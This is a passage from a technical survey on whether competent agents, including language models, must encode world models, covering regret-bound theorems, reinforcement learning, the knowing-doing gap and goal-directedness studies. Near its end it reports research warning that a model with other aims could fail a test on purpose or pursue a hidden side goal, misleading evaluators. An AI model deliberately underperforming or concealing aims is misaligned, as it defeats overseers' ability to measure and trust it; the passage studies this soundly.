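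Predicting one token at a time does not limit how far ahead a model must look. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a model that gives the correct probability for every next token also gives the correct probability for the whole transcript. The people who wrote the text also often had plans, so the best forecast of someone's next command may depend on what they intend to do an hour later.

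Next-token training is short-sighted in a different way, because the model's predictions don't change the training text. Training therefore never rewards the model for steering a session towards a good ending. Neither theorem covers a base model, because both assume an agent that is good at achieving goals.

### What reinforcement learning changes

A simplified version of reinforcement learning repeats the conditioning step. The model generates new attempts at repairing the release, developers keep the successes, and the model learns to predict those. Playing safe succeeds five times as often as gambling, so each round multiplies the odds of playing safe by five:

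| Rounds | Plays safe | Succeeds | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 74% | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The habits of past developers matter less with each round. The model also observes the effects of its own actions, so it can learn that clearing the cache on a hunch doesn't reliably fix the test.

The model usually keeps some of its earlier behaviour, because developers often penalize it for drifting too far from that behaviour. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on divergence from the earlier policy, the best policy multiplies the odds of playing safe by $e^{0.4/\lambda}$, where 0.4 is the difference between the success rates. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the model plays safe 86% of the time and has a regret of 0.11. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it plays safe only 20% of the time, which is worse than after one round of conditioning.

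*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of reinforcement learning on Google's small Gemma2 models. One task was the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among buttons whose average payoffs it doesn't know. Reinforcement learning lowered the regret of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the smaller one tried more buttons. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the smaller model's average return rose from 0.15 to 0.75. The models still explored too little. A bonus for trying new buttons helped, because training can only reinforce actions a model sometimes takes.

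Copying can also work if the actor being copied is good enough. Schmied and colleagues also trained a model on 32,000 recorded games played by a near-optimal bandit algorithm, and the model's regret was comparable to the algorithm's. This fits the formula for conditioning, in which there is little to correct when the past actors were good.

Reinforcement learning therefore makes a language model more like the agent in the theorem, but only on the tasks used in training. A model with low regret on bandits or tic-tac-toe meets the competence premise for only a tiny part of the goals it covers.

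### A world model from prediction alone

A predictor that makes a poor agent may still contain accurate information about its environment. In the release example, prompting the model for success raises the odds of playing safe from 1:9 to 5:9. The model still mostly gambles, but comparing its answers with and without the prompt shows that playing safe works five times as often as gambling.

If the training text includes tool replies, there is a more direct argument that a model must learn a world model. After an agent runs the flaky test from the ready state, the transcript continues with "passed" 70% of the time, and a model can minimize its loss at that point only by predicting "passed" with probability 0.7. This argument doesn't involve goals, regret or the ability to return to earlier states. Zhu adds that next-token training can teach a model to infer which action caused an observed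 change when the text describes the change before the action.

What the argument needs is very accurate prediction. Let $L$ be the model's average loss per token in excess of the lowest achievable loss, and let $w$ be the share of training tokens that report this particular test result. From Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, it follows that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{L}{2w}}.$$

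With $L = 0.001$ and $w = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.07. If such results make up only one token in a thousand ($w = 0.001$), the bound rises to 0.71, which rules out very little. So a model could predict text very well on average and still be badly wrong about a rare command. Theorem 1, by contrast, covers every transition, because it assumes the agent is competent at goals about every transition.

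The logs must also resemble the situation in which the model will act. Suppose developers rerun only the failing tests they recognize as flaky, and 70% of these reruns pass. If half of all failures come from real bugs, an agent that reruns every failing test will see only 35% pass. A model that learned the 70% rate from the logs would overestimate how often the agent's reruns pass. Transcripts don't have this problem if the agents in them decided what to do using only what the transcript shows.

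### Good predictors with incoherent maps

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) examine how far nearly perfect prediction can be from a coherent world model. They study deterministic worlds with finitely many states, where a world model amounts to knowing which sequences of moves are possible. They prove that a model recovers the set of possible sequences exactly if and only if it is never wrong about which tokens can come next.

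A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking the state of the game. In Vafa and colleagues' variant of Connect Four, two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space is a legal choice. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 disks, it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two very different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so Vafa and colleagues check longer continuations. The model should allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, and different continuations after histories that lead to different states.

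Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Their data included 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were valid, and the models usually found the shortest route between two intersections. The models' activations also seemed to encode the taxi's location. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the predictions, it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route planning also broke down when detours were introduced.

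This doesn't contradict Theorem 1. On a fixed street map every transition probability is 0 or 1, so an agent that met the regret bound from every intersection would have to encode the map exactly. The taxi models' trouble with detours suggests that they didn't meet the bound.

Larger or better-designed networks may do better. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeats the taxi test with 48-layer networks (the smaller of the original models had 12 layers) and reports substantial gains from the added depth. So the incoherent maps are partly due to the networks used and don't establish a limit on prediction itself.

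Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test instead how a good predictor handles a new task. They trained a transformer on planetary orbits simulated with Newton's laws until it could accurately predict orbits in solar systems it hadn't encountered. Then they trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet. If the network had organized its knowledge around Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough. But the forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law changed with the sample of solar systems. In the board game Othello, the network's generalizations depended more on which next moves were legal than on the board itself. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which revisits this problem, notes that gravitational forces failed to emerge even with 20 billion training tokens, and that the reason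 was unclear.

Richens and colleagues' definition, though, requires a network to have the probabilities of what happens next, not to represent forces. An accurate predictor of orbits has those probabilities for planets that nobody disturbs. But if a spacecraft could fire an engine, patterns in undisturbed orbits would no longer be enough to predict its path. The orbit data contain no such actions, so the experiment can't show whether a predictor trained on data that included them would have learned their effects.

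### A model trained to simulate environments

*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes the most direct attempt so far to get a world model by this route. The Qwen team trained two language models to predict the next observation $o_{t+1}$ from a description of the environment, the earlier observations and the agent's actions through $a_t$. There are seven kinds of environment: terminals, software repositories, search engines, web browsers, Android phones, desktop operating systems, and tools that agents call through a common protocol. For the three graphical kinds, the models predict a text description of the screen.

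The team collected more than 10 million interaction records and trained the models in three stages. The models first learned to predict observations directly, then to reason before predicting. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded faithful simulations, using scores from a written rubric and automatic rules.

To evaluate its models, the team recorded five frontier models working on nine existing benchmarks and had a judge compare the simulated observations with the real ones on five dimensions. It reports that its models significantly outperformed existing frontier models. The team also used the simulator to train other agents, including in about 4,000 simulated environments for the agent software OpenClaw, and found larger gains than from training in real environments alone. In a separate experiment, training agents to predict observations as a warm-up improved their results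 on seven benchmarks.

These results support the prediction route better than the taxi and orbit experiments do, because the data contain actions and the environments resemble those in which language models work. However, they come from the developer's own benchmark, and a simulated reply can look faithful even when the model gives it the wrong probability. If a judge compares the simulated result of the flaky test with a single recorded result, a simulator that always writes "passed" matches the record 70% of the time. One that writes "passed" with the correct probability of 0.7 matches only 58% of the time, since $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Rewarding matches could therefore train a model to always simulate the most common result and lose the correct probability it had learned from prediction.

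Learning to predict observations during the warm-up improved the agents, which suggests the information was useful to them. But they still needed training in choosing actions.

### Stating the right answer and doing something else

Language models often fail to act on information they can state, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. Schmied and colleagues measured it by asking the 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 model to play bandit games, in which a player repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown average payoffs. The model was told to use a standard algorithm that scores each button by its average payoff so far, plus a bonus for buttons with few tries, and presses the one with the highest score. The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. When its calculation was correct, however, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed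 the best-scoring button among those it had already tried.

Smaller models can do poorly both at reasoning correctly and at acting on correct reasoning. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test with three buttons on two models of 7 billion parameters. The original Qwen model reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps and acted accordingly in 41.6% of those. For a version trained further to read research papers, the figures were 16.5% and 50.3%.

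More capable models still have a version of the problem. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had four of them manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, affected costs, and the models had to infer them from noisy reports. Each week the models explained their reasoning and placed an order. The researchers compared the resulting costs with those of a simple ordering rule that ignores the reports (a skill of 0) and a policy that draws exact statistical inferences from the same reports (a skill of 1):

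| Model | Hidden problems named | Skill | Cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 runs |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 runs |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 runs |

All four models recognized the problems about equally well, usually in the week they began, but the costs they incurred differed enormously. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a blocked port but declined to order more units because 104 were already on their way, even though those units were stuck behind the blockage. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by spending far more on orders and fees than the closure would have cost.

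Deb and Krishnan conclude that the failures lie in choosing actions and not in estimating the state. That conclusion may be premature, because the reference policy knows the true transition probabilities, while the models received only a description in words. For example, the policy knows that port congestion persists from one week to the next with probability 0.85. A model that names the congestion but misjudges how long it will last represents the state but lacks part of what Richens and colleagues call a world model. Each model played each scenario only once, but the differences in skill are too large for that to explain them.

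In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Using 3,194 decisions, they estimated the model's beliefs about its location from its activations, and the value it placed on each position from its behaviour. They then calculated how much value each move lost relative to the best move under those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning didn't make the decoded beliefs more accurate, as a probe identified the exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. In three cases the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

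The size of this gap depends on rough estimated values. These values correctly predicted which of four moves the model chose only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. The wall collisions are easier to interpret, but three cases are too few to show how common such failures are.

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), the gap was the main source of error for every strong system studied, including a reasoning model. The paper suggests that the gap has several causes. Depending on the case, a system failed to combine facts it had, followed an irrelevant cue, or chose the wrong next sub-goal. In simulated household tasks, one fast model read the situation almost perfectly. Telling it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points, but supplying more facts didn't have this effect.

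None of this contradicts the necessity theorems, which infer a world model from competence and don't claim that a world model guarantees competence. But it limits what an outsider can infer from these systems' choices. Someone who saw only Gemma's button presses could detect its preference for familiar buttons but not the scores it had correctly worked out. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a practical remedy in which the model writes out the algorithm and an external interpreter executes it. The choices would then reflect the calculation, but the model and the interpreter would be making them together.

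## Instructions in ordinary language as goals

An agent can also choose badly because it has misunderstood the request. The theorems exclude this possibility because their goals are formulas that are either true or false of any given course of events, so the agent and its examiner can't disagree about what counts as success. Some researchers train agents that take temporal-logic formulas as input, and Richens and colleagues note that these agents match their setting precisely. Chat models, however, get their instructions in ordinary language. Even the theorem by Khetarpal and colleagues about "language-conditioned intents" states its tasks in logic.

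Lu and colleagues point out that many tasks behave like a set of temporal rules even when someone describes them in ordinary language. Even if they do, the model still has to work out the rules from the description. Applying the theorems to a chat model therefore requires the extra premise that the model nearly always works out which goal its examiner had in mind.

### What a misreading costs

Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the model misreads an instruction, and assume that a misreading always means failure. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the model has the right goal and does at least $1-\delta$ times as well as the best possible agent. Its regret can therefore rise to

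$$\delta' = 1-(1-\varepsilon)(1-\delta).$$

This matters most for the version of the theorem that covers agents that randomize. The main term of Cifuentes's error bound is proportional to $\sqrt{L}$, where $L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$. For a model that would have a regret of 0.2 if it understood everything, misreadings have the following effect:

| Probability of a misreading | Regret | Growth of the main error term |
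|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 51% |
| 0.375 | 0.50 | no bound left |

Occasional misreadings have little effect on the bound, but a misreading rate of 37.5% removes it, because an agent with a regret of one half could choose its first action in every bet by tossing a coin.

The formula assumes that each misreading occurs at random, independently of the others. But a deterministic model reads the same sentence the same way every time. If it misreads one sentence in ten, its regret is 1 on the goals those sentences express and at most 0.2 on the others. The original theorem requires the regret bound to hold for every goal, so one misread sentence is enough to violate it.

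But a misreading doesn't always lead to failure. In the ten-run bets on the flaky test, a model might read "at most seven passes" as "fewer than seven". It would then take the wrong side at $k=7$, with a regret of 0.38, and the right side everywhere else. It would switch at 8, so the outsider would record a pass rate of 0.8. With a thousand runs, the same mistake would shift the estimate by only 0.001.

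The outsider can't distinguish this slip from a false belief, because a model that interprets the bet correctly but estimates that the test passes 80% of the time also switches at 8. One remedy is to offer the model the same bets on a simulated coin with a stated bias. If it switches at the wrong point there, the cause must be the wording or the arithmetic.

### Why one instruction is not enough

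*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* shows that one goal reveals little about the environment, so one sentence is not enough, even though each additional sentence could be misread. In the paper's setup, an outsider knows how many states and actions there are but considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. The outsider then learns which policy is optimal for a single reward function, which assigns a reward to each state.

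The policies in question are deterministic and depend only on the current state, so there are $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ of them. If we swap the effects of two actions in some state, an environment where one policy is optimal becomes an environment where another is. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties have probability zero. Learning the optimal policy narrows the possibilities by a factor of $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$, which amounts to exactly

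$$|\mathcal{S}|\log_2|\mathcal{A}| \text{ bits.}$$

The result holds for any reward function that isn't the same in every state, whether the agent maximizes discounted, average or (with a minor condition) finite-horizon reward.

For the flaky test, which has three states and two actions, an optimal policy provides 3 bits of information. If the reward is for being in passed, the best policy is to rerun from ready, rerun from passed and reset from failed, whether the pass rate is 0.01 or 0.99. In general, an environment of this size has 12 free probabilities, and 3 bits leave those probabilities almost entirely undetermined. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size that Richens and colleagues used in their experiments, one optimal policy would provide about 46 bits of information on 1,900 free probabilities.

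A coding agent could therefore be excellent at "make the test pass" without encoding the pass rate. Each further instruction of this kind adds at most the same number of bits, because it reveals one more choice from the same list of policies. Richens and colleagues see a parallel with inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Researchers need the optimal policy in several environments to determine the reward fully, just as they need the optimal policy for several goals to determine the environment fully.

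The exact figure depends on how much the outsider already knows. Someone who knows what "reset" does learns less from seeing an agent use it. The paper also leaves open what happens when a policy is only nearly optimal, randomizes or uses memory, and all three are usually true of a language model. The formula therefore gives a poor estimate of how much a real model's behaviour reveals, but the flaky test shows that the underlying problem doesn't depend on these details.

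### Goals with two alternatives

The bets in the original proof combine hundreds of alternatives in one formula. Cifuentes calls the number of alternatives a goal's *width*, and his Theorem 4 proves that a width of 2 is enough. Richens and colleagues' simpler procedure already used goals of width 2, such as "the first $r$ runs all fail, or the first $n$ runs all pass".

In Cifuentes's proof, the outsider proceeds in three steps:

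1. Offer one failure against one pass. The agent's choice shows which is likelier. Let $p$ be the probability of the rarer result, which here is a failure, at 0.3.
2. Offer one rare result against $n$ common ones in a row. If the agent prefers the long streak, $p$ can't be much more than $(\ln n)/n$, and the outsider records it as zero.
3. Otherwise, keep the common streak at $n$ and lengthen the rare one. An optimal agent prefers $r$ rare results as long as $p^r \ge (1-p)^n$, which is the same as $r/n \le \ln(1-p)/\ln p$. The switch point gives this ratio of logarithms to within $1/n$, and the ratio determines $p$.

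With $n=10$, the switch between two and three failures shows that the pass rate is between 0.698 and 0.755. The simpler procedure turned this switch into an estimate of 0.72.

Cifuentes proves that, for an optimal agent, goals of depth $2n+1$ give an error of at most $2\ln(n+1)/n$. He presents this as an improvement on the original theorem, whose error bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the new bound is weaker at moderate depths. For the flaky test at depth 201, the new bound is 0.09 and the original is 0.05. The two are about equal at a depth of 2,000.

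The advantage is clearer for flawed agents. Each additional failure multiplies the odds of the rare streak by 0.3. An agent with a regret of 0.2 can take the wrong side only when the two sides' odds are within 20% of each other, which happens for at most one value of $r$. In the original bets, the odds change more gradually from one $k$ to the next, especially when there are many runs, so a flawed agent can take the wrong side at more values of $k$. Theorem 4 uses goals of depth $6n+1$ to cover flawed agents. It requires a deterministic policy and a regret below one half, though Cifuentes says he assumed the limit on regret only to simplify the proof.

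The drawback is that long streaks almost never happen. With $n=100$, the best possible agent would get its hundred passes about once in three quadrillion attempts, so no examiner could measure regret on that goal by counting successes. In the original bets near the switch point, by contrast, each side wins about half the time.

### From the formula to the sentence

An experimenter can easily fit a two-way goal into a sentence, but the original bets fit too, because English has words for counting. Low width therefore simplifies the logic of the goals more than their wording. It also greatly reduces the number of goals an agent must be good at. At depth 2, the flaky test has about 680 million pairs of sequences, compared with more than $2^{36{,}864}$ goals of unlimited width.

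An obvious way to phrase a two-way goal is "Open with rerun and get three failures in a row, or open with reset and get ten passes in a row." Most people would take this to allow as many attempts as necessary, which can ruin the measurement because retries hide the pass rate. The sentence would have to specify that the *first* three runs from ready must all fail, or that the *first* ten must all pass.

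A scaffolded agent that can run the test could act on the corrected sentence. The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds, but a chat model's success would depend on the user, although its recommendation is evidence about what it believes.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In the theorems, the agent has the whole goal before its first action, whereas people often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this hurts performance. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, for tasks such as writing a function, querying a database or solving a maths problem, and split each into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. These are some of the average scores, out of 100:

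| Model and task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4.1, maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |

Across all models and tasks, spreading the instruction over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39%. When the models got all the pieces in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording itself caused little of the drop.

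If we counted the whole 39% as misreadings, the misreading rate would be just over the 37.5% at which Cifuentes's bound disappears for a model with $\delta=0.2$. This conversion is very rough. Two of the six tasks have graded scores rather than pass-or-fail ones, and the models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The scoring was also lenient in one respect, because a correct answer at any turn ended the conversation as a success.

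Misunderstanding the final instruction didn't cause all of the loss either. Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong answers. Ending the conversation with a message that restated every piece raised GPT-4o's score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but it had scored 93.0 with the original instruction. Almost half of the loss remained even after the model had the complete goal. Answering early would severely hurt an agent's performance in an either-or bet, because the agent can't take back an opening move made before it knows which side the move stands for.

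Spreading out the instruction mainly made the models less reliable. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). Scores on the good runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Setting the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero did not restore the determinism that the original theorem requires. In tests on GPT-4o and its smaller version, a gap of about 30 points remained when both the model and the simulated user ran at zero temperature.

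### Vague requests, refusals and conflicting orders

A request like "make this test less flaky" doesn't specify how reliable the test must be. The examiner can set a threshold, such as a 95% pass rate, but the model has to guess it. Vague wording also makes it unclear what pass rate to infer from a model's bet. Suppose a model bets that "most" of the next ten runs will pass. If "most" means more than five, an optimal bettor's choice implies a pass rate above about 0.55. If it means more than seven, the same choice implies a pass rate above about 0.74.

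The examiner could instead let the user decide whether the work is good enough. This gives the goal a definite success condition but also makes the user's verdict part of the environment. If the user will accept any confident explanation, a model could have low regret by giving one, even if it doesn't encode how often the test passes.

Refusals are easier to handle if they are random. Cifuentes's proof assumes only that the probabilities of the two openings add up to at most 1, so the model can also give a third response, such as a refusal. If a model refuses 40% of the time and otherwise picks the better side, its regret is 0.4 and the proof still works. If it refuses 60% of the time, the regret premise fails, even though the remaining answers are just as informative. An outsider would do better to ignore the refusals and compare only the openings the model chose.

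That doesn't help when a model always refuses requests on a certain subject. For example, a developer may train a model never to delete backups. Because it refuses, the model has a regret of 1 on every bet that requires deleting them, even if it knows perfectly well what deletion would do. The outsider therefore learns nothing about the consequences of deletion from those bets.

Companies that build products on a chat model, often called operators, usually give it standing instructions that the user doesn't see. These can conflict with the user's requests, as when an operator writes "never edit the test files" and a user asks the model to delete a failing test. If the goal is to satisfy both, the best achievable probability of success is zero, so every agent meets the regret bound. If the model obeys the operator, its regret is 0 when the goal is the operator's instruction and 1 when the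 goal is the user's request. The theorem can accommodate either goal, but an evaluator has to choose one before measuring regret.

A hidden instruction can also distort the outsider's estimate. Suppose an operator forbids the model to begin a session with a reset. In the ten-run bets, the model then opens with "rerun" whatever the odds. The outsider never sees the model switch and might conclude that the test always passes. But the model's regret at $k=9$ is 0.97, so anyone who checks the competence premise will find that it fails and that the conclusion is unsupported.

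### Whether models use their abilities

A model may understand a request and still make little use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a paper that Richens co-authored, proposed a way to measure this. They compare a model's average score $R$ with the score $R_c$ it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities, and with the score $R_0$ of an agent acting at random:

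$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}.$$

A value of 1 means the model does as well as it can, and 0 means it does no better than chance. To estimate $R_c$, they test each required skill separately and then simulate a model that combines those skills properly.

Goal-directedness differs from regret, which compares the agent with the best possible one. A weak model that tries its hardest can have a goal-directedness of 1 and high regret. A model can also have low regret without being very goal-directed. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights are random numbers between 5 and 10 centimetres. With five blocks to choose from, two random ones add up to 15 centimetres on average and the two tallest to 17.5. If a model could reach 17 with its measuring skills but only reaches 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5, though its tower is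 only 9% shorter than the best one.

The models could measure a block as often as they liked, with a typical error of 10% of its height. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 9.65, 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres for three of them. With errors of about a centimetre, those readings are too close to show which of the three is tallest. Gemini wrote that it should probably measure again, but built without doing so.

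Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked similarly across tasks, and the length of the text didn't explain the shortfall. The tests had to leave out reasoning models because they frequently invented the environment's replies.

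They also varied the tone of the prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Urging the model to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level it was capable of, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The goal was the same in each case, so a formula expressing the goal would not capture the difference. Anyone inferring a world model from a chat model's choices would have to keep the tone constant along with the rest of the wording.

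A model that seems to make little effort may also be pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly. Such training could lead a model to stop measuring sooner.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested for a competing aim more directly. They asked gpt-oss-20b, the model that Okcu and colleagues studied, to reach a goal square in a small grid. The model saw the whole grid and each move had a predictable effect, so the task met several of the original theorem's premises. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless.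 The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key.

These detours barely affected the success rate, which remained at 98.9%. Because the theorem's goals have no deadline, a model can pursue a second aim along the way and still have almost no regret.

The second aim matters more when it influences a choice between two options. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Because the paths were equally good, this preference need not have lowered its chance of reaching the goal. But an observer who assumed that the model always picks the path with the better odds would conclude that the path with the key was safer.

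Arghal and colleagues also warn that a system with different aims could behave as asked, or deliberately fail a test, when that serves those aims. If a model wins the bets, its choices still reveal the pass rate, whatever its reasons, because the theorem's premise concerns only results. But losing on purpose violates the premise, and the model's choices could then mislead the outsider. For example, if it bet as though the flaky test passed 40% of the time, the outsider would record 0.4.

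## How competent the agent must be

A model can violate the competence premise by making a mistake, not only in the extreme case where it loses on purpose. Theorem 1 applies the same regret limit to every goal in the tested set, so an agent's $\delta$ is its regret on the goal it handles worst.

There are eleven ten-run bets on the flaky test, with $k$ running from 0 to 10. Suppose an agent gets at most one of them wrong:

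| Wrong choice at | Regret on that bet | Average regret | Estimate from the first switch | Estimate from all eleven bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| $k=2$ | 0.998 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| $k=9$ | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

Either mistake pushes $\delta$ so close to 1 that Theorem 1 guarantees almost nothing. Its error bound is 0.85 after the mistake at $k=9$ and more than 1 after the mistake at $k=2$. The original procedure stops at the first "at most" answer, so the mistake at $k=2$ ruins the actual estimate, while the mistake at $k=9$ doesn't change it.

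The last column uses a formula from Nayebi, which subtracts one half from the number of bets on which the agent takes the "more than" side, then divides the result by the number of runs. One wrong answer can change this estimate by at most 0.1 with ten runs and 0.01 with a hundred.

### The 20-state experiment

Richens and colleagues had the same problem with their own agents. Their random environment had 20 states, and each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each of eleven amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. They then used the simplified procedure, which compares streaks, with goals of depth 10 to 600.

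For every amount of experience and at every depth, the agents had a regret of 1 on some goals. Regret can easily get this high when goals involve long streaks, because streaks magnify small errors. Suppose an agent believes that the flaky test passes 72% of the time, when the true rate is 70%. If it can bet on either 100 passes in a row or 26 failures in a row, it picks the passes. The failures are nearly 80 times more likely, so its regret is 0.99, although its belief is off by only two percentage points.

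The researchers therefore looked at the average regret over all the goals in the procedure, and at the average error of the recovered probabilities. These are some of the average errors:

| Maximum depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

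Richens and colleagues report that the average error falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the bound in Theorem 1 does. But their $n$ is the greatest goal depth at which an agent keeps its average regret to 0.04. Agents with more experience reach greater depths and also yield better models, so the trend compares different agents. For any one agent, longer goals soon stop helping. Between depth 10 and depth 600, the error of the most experienced agents fell from 0.066 and levelled off at 0.031, whereas a $1/\sqrt{n}$ decline would have brought it below 0.01.

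The error that remains at great depths may come from the agents' own uncertainty about their environment, which is about as large by a rough calculation. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 100 combinations, so 10,000 random steps try each one about 100 times. An estimate of a one-in-five probability from 100 tries will be off by about 0.03 on average. Longer questions can measure an agent's beliefs more precisely, but without correcting errors in those beliefs.

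The agents were also built with a world model. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used those estimates to plan its bets. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment is good evidence that an outsider can recover a world model from an agent's behaviour even when the regret premise fails. It doesn't test whether an agent built without an explicit model, as most language models are, acquires one by becoming competent.

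### Low regret on average

Nayebi's Theorem 1 turns the average version into a proof. It keeps the finite, communicating, stationary and fully observed environment and uses the same bets, but it allows the policy to randomize and limits only the average regret, $\bar\delta$, over all transitions and all values of $k$. For bets on $N$ runs, the average error of the recovered probabilities is at most

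$$t_\gamma N^{-1/2} \;+\; \bar\delta / c(\gamma),$$

plus a remainder that shrinks like $1/N$. Here $t_\gamma$ is the square root of $(1+2\gamma)/(1-2\gamma)$, and $c(\gamma) = 4\gamma/(1+2\gamma)$, as before. Anyone applying the theorem may choose $\gamma$ freely between 0 and one half.

The first of the two main terms comes from close bets, in which each side's chance of winning is within $\gamma$ of one half. A wrong choice there adds little regret, so the proof allows for either choice. By Chebyshev's inequality, close bets occur only where $k$ is within $t_\gamma$ standard deviations of the expected number of successes, and their share of all bets shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. The second term comes from the remaining, clear bets, in which a wrong choice adds more regret, so an agent with low average regret can make few wrong choices.

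With $\gamma = 0.25$ and an average regret of 0.05, the main terms add up to 0.25 for a hundred runs and 0.09 for ten thousand. More runs can't bring the total below 0.075. A different $\gamma$ would lower this floor a little, but never below the average regret, because $c(\gamma)$ is always less than 1. The floor exists because an agent with an average regret of 0.05 can be completely wrong on one bet in twenty, however many bets there are, and this alone can shift the estimate by 0.05. Under the original premise, by contrast, the error shrinks to zero as the goals get longer, for any fixed $\delta$ below 1.

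An average can also hide an error about the transitions that matter most. The flaky test has 18 combinations of state, action and next state, and 16 of them have a probability of 0 or 1. Suppose an agent knows those 16 but believes the test passes half the time. It chooses wrongly at $k=5$ and $k=6$ in the ten-run bets about a pass, and it makes two matching mistakes in the bets about a failure. Its average regret over all the bets is only 0.013, although its estimate of the pass probability, the one thing in this environment that is hard to know, is off by 0.2. Anyone who reports a low average regret should therefore also report the average for the uncertain transitions alone.

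### Why a coin toss sets the limit

Language models usually sample their output, so the same bet can get different answers on different occasions. Cifuentes handles this in his Theorem 2, which keeps the worst-case premise but allows random policies. The outsider now looks at how likely each opening is and finds the last $k$ at which the agent is at least as likely to open on the "more than" side. Dividing that $k$ by $N$ gives an estimate with an error of at most

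$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For a fifty-fifty transition, a hundred runs and $\delta = 0.2$, this bound is 0.087. The original theorem's bound for a deterministic agent with the same regret is 0.056.

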